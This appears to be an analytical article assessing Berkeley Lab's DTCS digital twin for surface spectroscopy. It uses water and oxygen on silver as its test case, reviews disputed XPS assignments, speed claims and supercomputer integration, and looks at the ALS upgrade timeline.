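The network in the thesis has twelve reactions, counting most forward and backward steps separately. The table gives the free-energy change for each distinct step at room temperature. A negative number means the step is favourable.

| Step | At 0.1 Torr of water | At 10⁻⁶ Torr |
|---|---|---|
| Vapour attaches next to an oxygen atom | −0.28 eV | +0.02 eV |
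| Vapour attaches next to a hydroxyl | −0.14 eV | +0.16 eV |
| Vapour attaches on its own | +0.14 eV | +0.43 eV |
| Attached water and oxygen become two hydroxyls | −0.32 eV | −0.32 eV |
| More vapour joins water next to a hydroxyl | −0.02 eV | +0.29 eV |
| Water moves away from a hydroxyl | +0.28 eV | +0.28 eV |
| Water moves away from an oxygen atom | +0.41 eV | +0.41 eV |

Water does not stick to bare silver at either pressure tested, so the chemistry depends on oxygen already on the surface. At 0.1 Torr, water attaches next to an oxygen atom and reacts with it to form two hydroxyls, which attract more water. The model predicted that this would use up all the bare oxygen, and the measured spectrum agreed, with a strong hydroxyl peak, moderate water peaks and no detectable oxygen atoms. At 10⁻⁶ Torr, about a billionth of atmospheric pressure, both the model and the measurement showed mostly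 oxygen atoms and a little hydroxyl.

The team then varied the pressure at 298 K (room temperature). The amount of hydroxyl rose with pressure up to about 0.01 Torr and then fell, because forming it takes two neighbouring sites and water was filling them. Calculation and experiment showed the same trend. In another series, the team kept the pressure at 0.1 Torr and heated the silver. The model predicted that the water would leave and that oxygen atoms would reappear at about 423 K (150 °C), and the measurements generally agreed. But the measured hydroxyl also declined, while the model predicted almost no decline. Qian suggests that stray hydrogen in the chamber combined with hydroxyl and left as water, a reaction missing from the network.

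According to the journal abstract, the network predicts amounts over time from 298 to 798 K and from 10⁻⁶ to 1 Torr, in good agreement with the measurements. The thesis describes only two sets of experimental checks within this range, one varying the pressure at room temperature and the other varying the temperature at 0.1 Torr. A condition such as 600 K and 0.001 Torr is far from both.

### How far the agreement goes

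The model used quantum mechanics to predict the right species in roughly the right amounts across a 100,000-fold range of pressure, which is an achievement. But the calculation and the experiment were not fully independent. The fits that produced the measured amounts used the calculated peak spacings, and the model started with one oxygen atom for every four surface silver atoms, a ratio the team estimated from the low-pressure spectra.

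The model needed that starting oxygen because none of its reactions can produce any on clean silver. The team left out the direct splitting of water, citing a barrier of 1.80 eV. By Eyring's formula, a given molecule would cross a barrier that high about once in 14 billion years at room temperature. The omission is sensible, but it means the network does not explain where the first oxygen came from.

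The rates are a bigger problem, because the thesis calculates rate constants with a formula like Eyring's but puts the free-energy change of the reaction where the barrier should be. In the formula's usual form, the step that turns water and oxygen into two hydroxyls would then run more than 10¹⁸ times per second, about 100,000 times faster than atoms vibrate. Applying the formula in both directions also squares the ratio between the forward and reverse rates, which exaggerates how far each reaction goes. The two steps in which water moves away have no reverse reactions, so water can circulate at equilibrium with nothing to drive it. A model like this can still predict which species dominates, since that depends mostly on the signs of the free energies, but it cannot predict how quickly hydroxyl appears.

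The low-pressure result is also puzzling. At 10⁻⁶ Torr, the free energies of two steps in the table add up to −0.30 eV for turning water vapour and an oxygen atom into two hydroxyls. At equilibrium, this would leave fewer than one oxygen atom in 10,000 unreacted, yet oxygen atoms dominated both the simulation and the measurement. Qian attributes this to a balance in the attachment step, but the free energies don't support that explanation by themselves. Perhaps the simulation contained too little water to react with all the oxygen, since the thesis links the total amount of water to the pressure, whereas a real chamber keeps supplying more. In the experiment, an unknown barrier could have held the reaction back, or the peak might not have come from oxygen atoms.

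The free energies are uncertain too. For the reaction that makes two hydroxyls, an appendix to the thesis gives −0.47 eV instead of −0.32 eV. Either value favours hydroxyl, but the difference changes the equilibrium constant about 340-fold at room temperature.

The journal article or DTCS could still treat this better, since one purpose of the inverse loop is to correct rates with measured spectra. But this affects how strongly a match with the earlier theory would support DTCS, especially the lab's claim that it predicts *when* species appear.

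### Fifty years of oxygen on Ag(111)

The experimental side of the comparison depends on knowing which species produces each peak. This has been surprisingly hard to establish for oxygen on Ag(111). *When seeing is not believing* (Michaelides, Reuter and Scheffler, 2005) recounts the history up to that year.

In 1972, Rovida and colleagues exposed silver crystals to oxygen and bounced slow electrons off them. On Ag(111), the pattern of reflected electrons showed that the surface had rearranged into a structure that repeated every four silver atoms in each direction. They first attributed this structure to intact oxygen molecules, but withdrew that explanation two years later, having noticed that the repeat distance in one plane of silver oxide, 1.159 nanometres, almost equals four silver spacings, 1.156 nanometres. A layer of oxide one unit thick would therefore fit neatly on the metal.

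In 1984 Grant and Lambert measured the oxygen 1s energy of this structure as 529.8 eV and accepted the oxide explanation. A year later Campbell measured 528.2 eV. The 1.6 eV difference is very large for XPS, about the same as the gap between hydroxyl and intact water on copper. Campbell argued that the higher value probably came from carbonate, a contaminant with a peak near 529.9 eV. Several later measurements gave 528.2 or 528.3 eV, and Michaelides and colleagues consider Campbell's value more reliable.

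The structure seemed settled soon after 2000. Carlisle and colleagues imaged the surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp tip over the surface and maps the tiny current between them. They saw a regular array of bright spots, apparently single atoms, and proposed an oxide layer with some of its silver missing. In 2003 two separate DFT studies found that this structure was the most stable at the relevant coverage. Michaelides had worked on one and Scheffler on the other.

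Two years later Michaelides, Reuter and Scheffler concluded that the model was either wrong or only metastable, meaning that the surface could lower its energy by rearranging. Earlier calculations had compared only the structures researchers had thought to try. The three tested more than 100 others and found several that were at least as stable. Removing two silver atoms from each repeating unit of the accepted structure lowered its energy by 0.3 to 0.4 eV, yet those were the atoms that the microscope images were thought to show.

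XPS data could not show which of the rival structures was correct. The researchers calculated the oxygen and silver core-level shifts for these structures and found nearly all of them compatible with the existing spectra. They wrote that even a model with this much support "may still be wrong or significantly incomplete".

An inverse method runs the same risk if its list of candidates is incomplete. A program choosing among the structures known in 2003 could have reported high confidence in the wrong one.

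### What later work settled

Two groups published a new structure in 2006, and one of their papers has "No silver oxide" in its title. In this structure, silver atoms form triangles of six, with oxygen in the furrows between them. Later work has largely kept this model. Rocha, Knop-Gericke and colleagues found that calculated and measured oxygen 1s energies agree for this four-by-four structure. They also concluded that oxygen atoms on unreconstructed silver are probably absent at equilibrium under the conditions typical of ethylene oxide production. The 2019 water study modelled oxygen on unreconstructed silver, but on a cooler surface and with less oxygen, conditions that make this form more plausible.

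The position of the main peak is now also well established. In *Characterization of Oxygenaceous Species Formed by Exposure of Ag(111) to Atomic Oxygen*, Turano, Farber and colleagues assign 528.2 eV to oxygen on the surface and 528.9 eV to a thicker phase that extends below it. Happel and colleagues found surface oxygen at 528.4 eV.

Even there, the X-rays can contribute to the silver's oxidation. *Near-Ambient Pressure Oxidation of Silver in the Presence of Steps* reports a second peak at 528.7 eV, which it attributes to bulk oxide. The peak was absent when the beam moved to a fresh spot and returned as the exposure continued, so the beam had caused at least part of the oxidation. The 2019 team checked for such damage by comparing different spots, and spectra taken before and after two hours of X-rays, and found it negligible.

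The cause of the signal around 530 eV remains disputed. Turano and colleagues assign a peak at 530.3 eV to hydroxyl formed from residual gas in the chamber, because the peak's size did not depend on how much oxygen they supplied and seemed to increase with the time since they last cleaned the crystal. *NO2 Adsorption on Oxygen-Modified Ag at Ambient Conditions* also favours hydroxyl. Happel and colleagues attribute most of their 530.2 eV peak to carbonate. They also measured the carbon 1s peak, and counting three oxygen atoms for each carbon accounted for most of the signal. A table in *Differentiation of strongly bound oxygen on silver* assigns 530.2 to 530.4 eV to sulphate, another contaminant.

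All of these assignments could be right, since different chambers contain different impurities. Happel and colleagues added no carbon, yet carbonate covered about 17 per cent of their silver in oxygen at 433 K. Reported energies for hydroxyl vary too. *Direct Observation of Hydroxyls Formed from Water and Oxygen on Ag(100)* (Easton, Stratton and colleagues, 2026) gives a value near 531 eV on a different crystal face, and an appendix to Qian's thesis gives 531.5 eV.

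The same uncertainty appears in the thesis. In the chapter on water, Qian assigns a peak at about 528.5 eV in the low-pressure spectrum to a silver oxide that is not on the surface. The model leaves this oxide out and gives surface oxygen a separate peak. In the appendix on carbon dioxide, however, Qian tentatively assigns a peak at the same 528.5 eV to oxygen atoms on the surface, which fits better with other groups' work. If that assignment is also right for the water spectra, the comparison left out the surface oxygen, and the peak that the model matched to it needs another explanation. Carbonate would be an obvious candidate. It would also explain why the peak persisted at low pressure, where oxygen atoms should have reacted according to the free energies.

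### The DTCS demonstration

Berkeley Lab briefly reports that the platform's predictions in the DTCS test "matched established experiments and theory", and that DTCS could predict how, when and where oxygen-containing species would appear on the silver within minutes. The wording is slightly ambiguous, but the rest of the announcement suggests that the minutes refer to the calculation rather than to the appearance of the species.

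In its public account, the lab does not give:

- the temperatures and pressures of the test;
- the number of species and reactions in the network;
- the differences between predicted and measured amounts or peak positions;
- the source of the experimental spectra, which could be the 2019 data or new measurements.

That account also does not state whether the inverse loop was used. The forward loop predicts how, when and where species appear. Qian's video demonstration also runs in the forward direction.

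DTCS could report where oxygen and water sit, in a limited sense, without simulating a map of the surface. The 2019 calculations already placed oxygen in the hollows and water on top of silver atoms, and the network distinguished water next to an oxygen atom from water on its own. If DTCS does produce a map, the 2019 spectra would be a weak test of it, because XPS averages over a large area and gives only indirect evidence about neighbours.

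### What the match is worth

According to the thesis, Qian built the 2019 reaction mechanism and did all the calculations. Crumlin was one of the study's senior authors. If DTCS uses the same network, free energies and binding energies, agreement with the 2019 theory would mainly show that the new code does the old calculation correctly. The 2019 theory already agreed with the experiments, so DTCS would then agree with them too, which would add little new evidence about silver.

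There are good reasons to start with a familiar surface, though. When a program gives a strange answer about an unfamiliar one, its developers can't tell whether they have found a bug or new chemistry. Trying to reproduce the 2019 results would catch a wrong sign in a free energy, a solver that fails on fast reactions or a core hole on the wrong atom. It would also give visiting researchers a worked example to run before they trust the software with their own samples. Kahk and Lischner tested their binding energies on molecules with known values for the same reason.

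Predicting new conditions would be a harder test. The team could fix the network and its rates using the room-temperature spectra, publish predictions for several untested combinations of temperature and pressure, and then take the measurements. They would need to choose conditions for which rival networks give different predictions, because almost any model would correctly predict that very hot silver in a near-vacuum has no water on its surface.

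DTCS could also be tested against work by other groups. Easton and colleagues found that the ratio of oxygen to hydroxyl on Ag(100) depends on temperature and exposure to water. DTCS would need new DFT calculations for that crystal face, but it could then predict a ratio that Qian and Crumlin did not help measure. An accurate prediction would suggest that the method works on other surfaces, as hoped in the 2019 paper, which recommended its procedure for other catalysts.

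The inverse loop exists to identify unknown networks, which is the hardest task. To test this, a colleague could secretly choose a network, simulate its spectra with realistic noise and give DTCS only the spectra. The test would have a definite right answer and would reveal identifiability problems as well as software errors. However, it would be too easy if the secret network came from a list DTCS already had, or if the simulated spectra lacked the contamination found in real chambers.

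The 2019 data also allow a more realistic test. When the team heated the silver, hydroxyl disappeared faster than their network predicted, and they suspected a missing reaction with hydrogen. DTCS could start from the original network and those heating spectra. Ideally, it would report that no choice of rates fits, propose the missing reaction and suggest a measurement to check it, such as adding a little hydrogen, rather than distort the other rates to get a close fit.

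Another useful test would be to add a trace of carbon dioxide to the water vapour without telling the person running DTCS, and see whether the software flags a peak that its network cannot explain or labels it oxygen or hydroxyl. With only the oxygen 1s band, it might well mislabel the peak, as experienced chemists have. Measuring the carbon 1s band too would make any resulting carbonate much easier to spot, but the lab does not say in its public account whether DTCS can fit the two bands together.

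## What "weeks to minutes" covers

Berkeley Lab makes three claims about the speed of DTCS. In the body of its announcement, it says the platform could cut the time needed to interpret measurements from weeks or months to minutes. In the summary at the top, it goes further and says DTCS could shorten "discovery timelines" from months to minutes. It also says researchers can observe a reaction, adjust the conditions and validate a hypothesis during a single experiment.

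The claim about interpretation has some support, because DTCS could make its predictions within minutes in the silver and water test. But the lab's public account does not give the number of minutes, the computer used, or the time Qian's team would have needed to do the same analysis by hand. "Weeks or months" therefore describes how long such work usually takes in the field, and nobody has published a timed comparison.

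The lab gives no example of faster discovery. The test reproduced known results, and a discovery also needs a measurement, which software can't speed up much. When Ye and colleagues exposed clean silver to carbon dioxide, the signal took an hour to level off, so faster analysis could not have cut that discovery to minutes. Two days later, Berkeley Lab dropped the "could" in its round-up and wrote that DTCS was "compressing discovery timelines from months to minutes". The round-up contains no new result to justify the stronger wording. The lab was more careful in the entry on a twin of the DIII-D fusion experiment, where it specified that the time needed to predict how the plasma behaves fell from weeks to seconds.

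The claim that researchers can change plans mid-experiment rests on a statement by Qian. It is plausible, but the lab gives no example of someone changing a temperature or pressure because of DTCS and learning something from it.

### What has to be true

An answer in minutes helps at a beamline only if interpretation is the slow step, the quantum calculations already exist, the reaction network contains the right species, and some beam time is left when the answer arrives. Even water on silver, which Qian's team knows well, clearly meets only two of these conditions: the calculations exist, and an answer in minutes would usually leave enough beam time to use it. A new alloy that nobody has studied may meet only one, though chemists would most like help with such materials.

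Interpretation is probably no longer the slow step on silver. Qian and Crumlin know roughly where the peaks lie, so cleaning the crystal, letting the surface settle and getting beam time may well take longer. On the alloy, interpretation could easily take months. Evidence from other light sources is mixed. In *Digital Twins for Enhanced Modeling and Control of Light Sources*, Edelen, Thayer and colleagues (2024) argue from their work at SLAC that scarce beam time creates a pressing need for real-time analysis. They also complain that staff spend a lot of time setting up the machine for each experiment, which DTCS does not reduce.

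The quantum calculations for silver and water have existed since 2019. For the alloy, someone would have to find the likely reaction steps and then calculate a barrier for each. Song, Zhang and Cheng write in *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026) that chemists must rediscover the main reaction pathway for each new material, and that calculating barriers is the most labour-intensive part of such studies.

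Their own system, CatDT, suggests this obstacle is shrinking. A user supplies a crystal structure and describes the reaction in ordinary language. AI agents then run tools that determine the surface, reaction steps, barriers and rates. Song and colleagues estimate that this whole process takes a researcher 6 to 30 hours of work per catalyst, while CatDT takes 5 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor. CatDT relies on machine-learned potentials, which are models trained on DFT results. Some of these reproduce DFT adsorption energies to within about 0.1 eV with roughly a six-thousandth of the computation.

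Barrier calculations are still the weak point. Their success rate rose from 41 to 84 per cent across 600 surfaces as CatDT learned from earlier attempts. At 84 per cent, all six calculations in a six-barrier network would succeed only 35 per cent of the time, assuming they are independent. For seven catalysts with published measurements, CatDT's predictions were between half and twice the experimental values. That is closer than errors of 0.1 eV would suggest, because an error of that size in a barrier changes the rate about fourfold even at 800 K. Some errors presumably cancelled, and they may not cancel on other surfaces.

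CatDT predicts rates and selectivities, not spectra, so a platform like DTCS would still need a core-hole calculation for every species. Qian's team is looking at the same shortcut, machine-learned potentials. The Qian Group's *Research* page lists a 2026 paper by Jana, Crumlin, Qian and others that benchmarks them on platinum and iridium oxide.

It is uncertain whether the network contains the right species even for silver, where chemists still disagree about the signal near 530 eV, and no one knows whether it does for the alloy. Speed can make a wrong network more harmful, since a researcher who gets a convincing but wrong answer on the first morning may spend the rest of the visit following it up.

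The timing condition depends on the other three. Ye and colleagues let the surface settle for at least half an hour under each new gas mixture, so a ten-minute calculation would finish well before the next useful spectrum could be taken. But if an unexpected peak appears, the researcher needs new DFT calculations before DTCS can use that peak, and whether those finish in time depends on the computer and how long the job waits in the queue.

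### An illustrative time budget

The numbers in this table are invented. They are for a team that takes some spectra, interprets them and returns for a follow-up measurement, with everything going right the first time.

| Step | Known surface, by hand | Known surface, DTCS | New surface, by hand | New surface, DTCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record first spectra | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
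| Run DFT calculations | already done | already done | 30 days | 30 days |
| Work out reactions and rates | 28 days | 10 minutes | 28 days | 10 minutes |
| Wait for more beam time | 180 days | none | 180 days | 180 days |
| Record follow-up spectra | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 212 days | 4 days | 242 days | 214 days |

On the known surface, working out the reactions becomes about 4,000 times faster, and the whole project becomes 53 times faster. Most of the time saved comes from not having to wait for a second visit, because the team has its answer during the first and can take the follow-up spectra straight away. An answer that took three hours would have been almost as good as one that took ten minutes.

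On the new surface, DTCS speeds up the same step by the same factor and saves only 28 days out of 242. The DFT results arrive a month after the team has gone home, so it has to apply for beam time as before. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the fraction of the original time spent on the accelerated step, and *s* is that step's speedup. For the new surface, *f* is 28/242, or 0.116, so the project can be at most 1.13 times as fast, even if DTCS returns results instantly.

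If a tool like CatDT cut the DFT step to half an hour, the wait would also disappear and the new surface would take about four days too. The total depends heavily on whether all the computing fits inside one visit. Teams could also shorten the total without new software by running the DFT calculations while they wait for their first beam time, since they usually know months ahead what they will measure. That works only for the species they expect.

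### Connecting a beamline to a supercomputer

When researchers see an unexpected result at the beamline, they need a calculation immediately, but supercomputer jobs normally wait in a queue. In a 2023 snapshot, NERSC had about 2,800 jobs running and 21,000 waiting. Bard (2023), in *Managing a highly heterogeneous workload at NERSC*, put the backlog for ordinary jobs at up to ten days.

To avoid the usual wait at NERSC, groups can apply to use a "realtime" queue, where small jobs typically start within a few minutes. For bigger jobs, NERSC can reserve hundreds of nodes (the individual computers in a supercomputer) for the hours when a group has beam time. These nodes would otherwise sit idle while the researchers adjust a sample or take a break, so NERSC fills the gaps with other jobs that it can interrupt.

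These services belong to what Berkeley Lab calls the Superfacility model. In its simplest form, the model is a fast network connecting an experiment to a supercomputing centre. *LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (Bard, Snavely and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to the software, tools and expertise that make the connection easy to use. Before the project began in 2019, a NERSC employee had to supervise data transfer and analysis for experiments at SLAC's X-ray laser. By the end of 2021, five of the project's eight science teams had shown they could analyse data from a remote facility without routine human help.

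A program can make the connection through an API, a set of commands that lets one piece of software control another. NERSC's *Superfacility API* describes how the beamline's software checks that NERSC is available, sends the raw data while the experiment is running, starts the analysis, collects the result and archives everything. A person can instead use a Jupyter notebook, a web page that holds code and its results, with the computing done at NERSC. DTCS runs in such a notebook, and NERSC names digital twins as one application of the Superfacility model. Neither NERSC nor the lab says in its public account whether DTCS collects spectra through the API or whether its users have access to the realtime queue.

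The ALS already uses this model daily at Beamline 8.3.2, where researchers rotate a sample in the X-ray beam and a computer combines the images into a 3D picture. Until recently, processing began only after the scan finished and could take tens of minutes. Now the images stream to NERSC as the detector records them, and the picture is ready less than ten seconds after the scan ends, according to Berkeley Lab. A student from Georgia Tech has used the system to study why feathers repel water. More than 30 people worked on the system over two years.

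DTCS uses the same supercomputing centre, but that alone is not a reason to expect the same result. Moving and processing the data was the hard part at Beamline 8.3.2, where a scan can exceed 50 gigabytes. A photoelectron spectrum may be only a few hundred numbers, which any network can transfer instantly. The beamline also uses the same method to build a 3D picture of a feather or a fuel cell, whereas DTCS needs a different set of species, energies and reactions for each new surface.

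Depending on a distant computer also exposes the work to outages, which Bard lists as the biggest remaining problem. Bard says a truly resilient workflow has to span several computing centres, but when NERSC staff tried moving established workflows to another Berkeley Lab cluster, they ran into all kinds of unexpected difficulties. The same could happen when the lab tries to install DTCS at other facilities.

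### Choosing the next measurement

Suppose the spectra so far leave two reaction networks equally likely. They could be the pair in Thommen's example, where an adsorbed species either leaves the surface on its own or leaves only when a gas molecule strikes it. Edelen and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimal experiment design for choosing what to do next. The program works out which models and parameters are likely given the data, then looks for the measurement that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. A common measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

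uncertainty = −Σ *P* log₂ *P*

where *P* is the probability of each network. Two equally likely networks give an uncertainty of exactly one bit. The value of a possible measurement is then:

expected gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty afterwards

Repeating the measurement at the same pressure adds no information, but at double the pressure, only the network in which the species leaves on its own predicts a rise. Suppose that, because of noise, a researcher would see a clear rise 90 per cent of the time if that network is right and 10 per cent of the time if the other one is. Either result would then give one network a probability of 90 per cent and reduce the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. With a smaller change in pressure, the chances of seeing a clear rise might be 70 and 30 per cent, and the expected gain would be only 0.12 bits.

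A useful program would also divide the gain from each measurement by the beam time it takes, and it would need the chemist's goal as an input. A chemist who cares only about how fast hydroxyl forms has no reason to spend an hour precisely measuring a rate that doesn't affect it.

When the rates are also uncertain, the program has to simulate many possible outcomes to estimate the gain. Simulating 20 candidate conditions with each of 1,000 plausible sets of rates takes 20,000 runs of the forward calculation. At a tenth of a second each, the runs take 33 minutes on one processor core and 20 seconds on a hundred, so a supercomputer could greatly shorten this step.

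Berkeley Lab does not say in its public account how DTCS ranks possible measurements. If both networks were wrong, a researcher could not tell from the calculation above.

### Advice and control

A person still decides whether to follow a recommendation. In their 2022 abstract, Qian and Crumlin hoped the twin would "augment the experimentalists' decision making", and everything the lab has described since fits that aim.

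Another AI system at the ALS has gone much further by running experiments on the accelerator itself. Berkeley Lab's *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments* describes this system, the Accelerator Assistant, which uses large language models. A physicist types a request in ordinary language, and the assistant writes a plan, finds the relevant signals among more than 230,000, retrieves old data, writes code and operates the machine. In one experiment, it stepped the gap between a device's magnets through 30 settings in both directions, took five readings at each and plotted how the height of the beam changed. Physicists can review the plan before the assistant operates any hardware.

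The lab says preparing an analysis with the assistant takes about a hundredth of the usual time. Like the fusion claim, this one is specific about what got faster.

DTCS is close to a simulator, while the Accelerator Assistant is much closer to a fully autonomous laboratory. There are good reasons to keep DTCS that way for now. Staff can read the assistant's plan to see whether it moves the wrong magnet, and they can usually put a magnet back. A suggestion from DTCS is harder to check, because a researcher has to judge whether the reaction network behind it is right, and that is what's in doubt. It can also be harder to undo, since heating a crystal can permanently change its surface.

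Berkeley Lab sometimes uses "autonomously" in a weaker sense. In the round-up, it says that a digital twin can "adjust autonomously" as new data arrive. This means that the model updates itself, which software could do without intervening in the experiment.

### DTCS 2.0 and outside use

Berkeley Lab gives no date for DTCS 2.0 in its public account and says only that it expects to share the platform with other institutions "within the next few years".

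The planned twins for infrared and Raman spectroscopy could help with the hardest problem in the silver work, separating species whose oxygen 1s peaks overlap. Both methods detect bond vibrations, which often differ between such species. Hydroxyl and carbonate, for example, vibrate at very different frequencies. Many universities also have their own infrared and Raman instruments, so a twin for either method could reach far more chemists than one that needs a synchrotron. Those chemists would not have to wait six months to test its suggestions.

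Berkeley Lab's 2025 job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Fellow, Digital Chemistry and Spectroscopy*, gives more detail about the group's direction than the announcement does. It doesn't name DTCS, but the job is to develop a digital twin that links theory with spectroscopy at interfaces. The duties include using language models and AI agents to manage supercomputer jobs, which matches the group's later work on automated XPS calculations. The new researcher would also build and benchmark modules for X-ray, infrared and Raman spectroscopy, document their assumptions, and "quantify sensitivity and uncertainty". Uncertainty estimates would help a researcher at the beamline more than another tenfold gain in speed. But the advertisement shows only what the group wants, and the lab has not said in its public account whether DTCS can do this yet.

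As of December 2026, there is little sign that anyone outside the lab uses DTCS. In 2021 Qian and Crumlin offered to share version 0.1 of the software and said they would "welcome collaboration and feedback in any form". Neither version of the 2026 announcement mentions a public release of the code or names an outside user. The Qian Group's publication list has no later paper that tests DTCS on another surface, and no independent group appears to have published a test either. Song and colleagues cite the DTCS study but built CatDT from other software.

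### What the ALS upgrade leaves room for

The announcement came at a good time to try DTCS on live experiments, two weeks after the Advanced Light Source returned to user operation on 3 February 2026 for its longest run since 2018. That run ended in early July, when the present shutdown began. The lab has not announced any DTCS results from that run.

The next chance is in 2027. After X-rays return to the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in late January, users will lose a month in the spring while staff commission part of the upgraded accelerator. For about six weeks after that, the ALS will be shut roughly four days a week. The ALS plans at least three months of beam from July. It does not expect to accept new general proposals in March 2027, so an outside group that wanted to test DTCS at Beamline 9.3.2 would need to have applied by 2 September 2026. Otherwise, it would have to use the route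 for urgent or short experiments, or join a team with an approved proposal.

On an earlier page about its upgrade, the Advanced Light Source (ALS) said it was considering reopening Beamline 9.3.2 afterwards and was looking for funding. The ALS now says the beamline will remain closed. Beamline 11.0.2.1, in the same building, is a reasonable alternative. It also offers APXPS, with photon energies up to 2,000 eV instead of 900, and Crumlin is on its staff. It will have more room for APXPS after the upgrade because a microscope that shares the beamline is closing. DTCS would need some adjustment for the new instrument, but the reactions and energies in its model would carry over.

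Beamline 11.0.2.1 will also shut down during the upgrade. The ALS expects the work to start in October 2027 at the earliest and last about 22 months. Beamlines will then restart one at a time, and full operation may take another six months or more. Qian's team can keep developing the software on stored spectra. But from the shutdown until at least August 2029, anyone who wants to use DTCS on a live APXPS experiment will need another synchrotron or a commercial instrument that doesn't require one.
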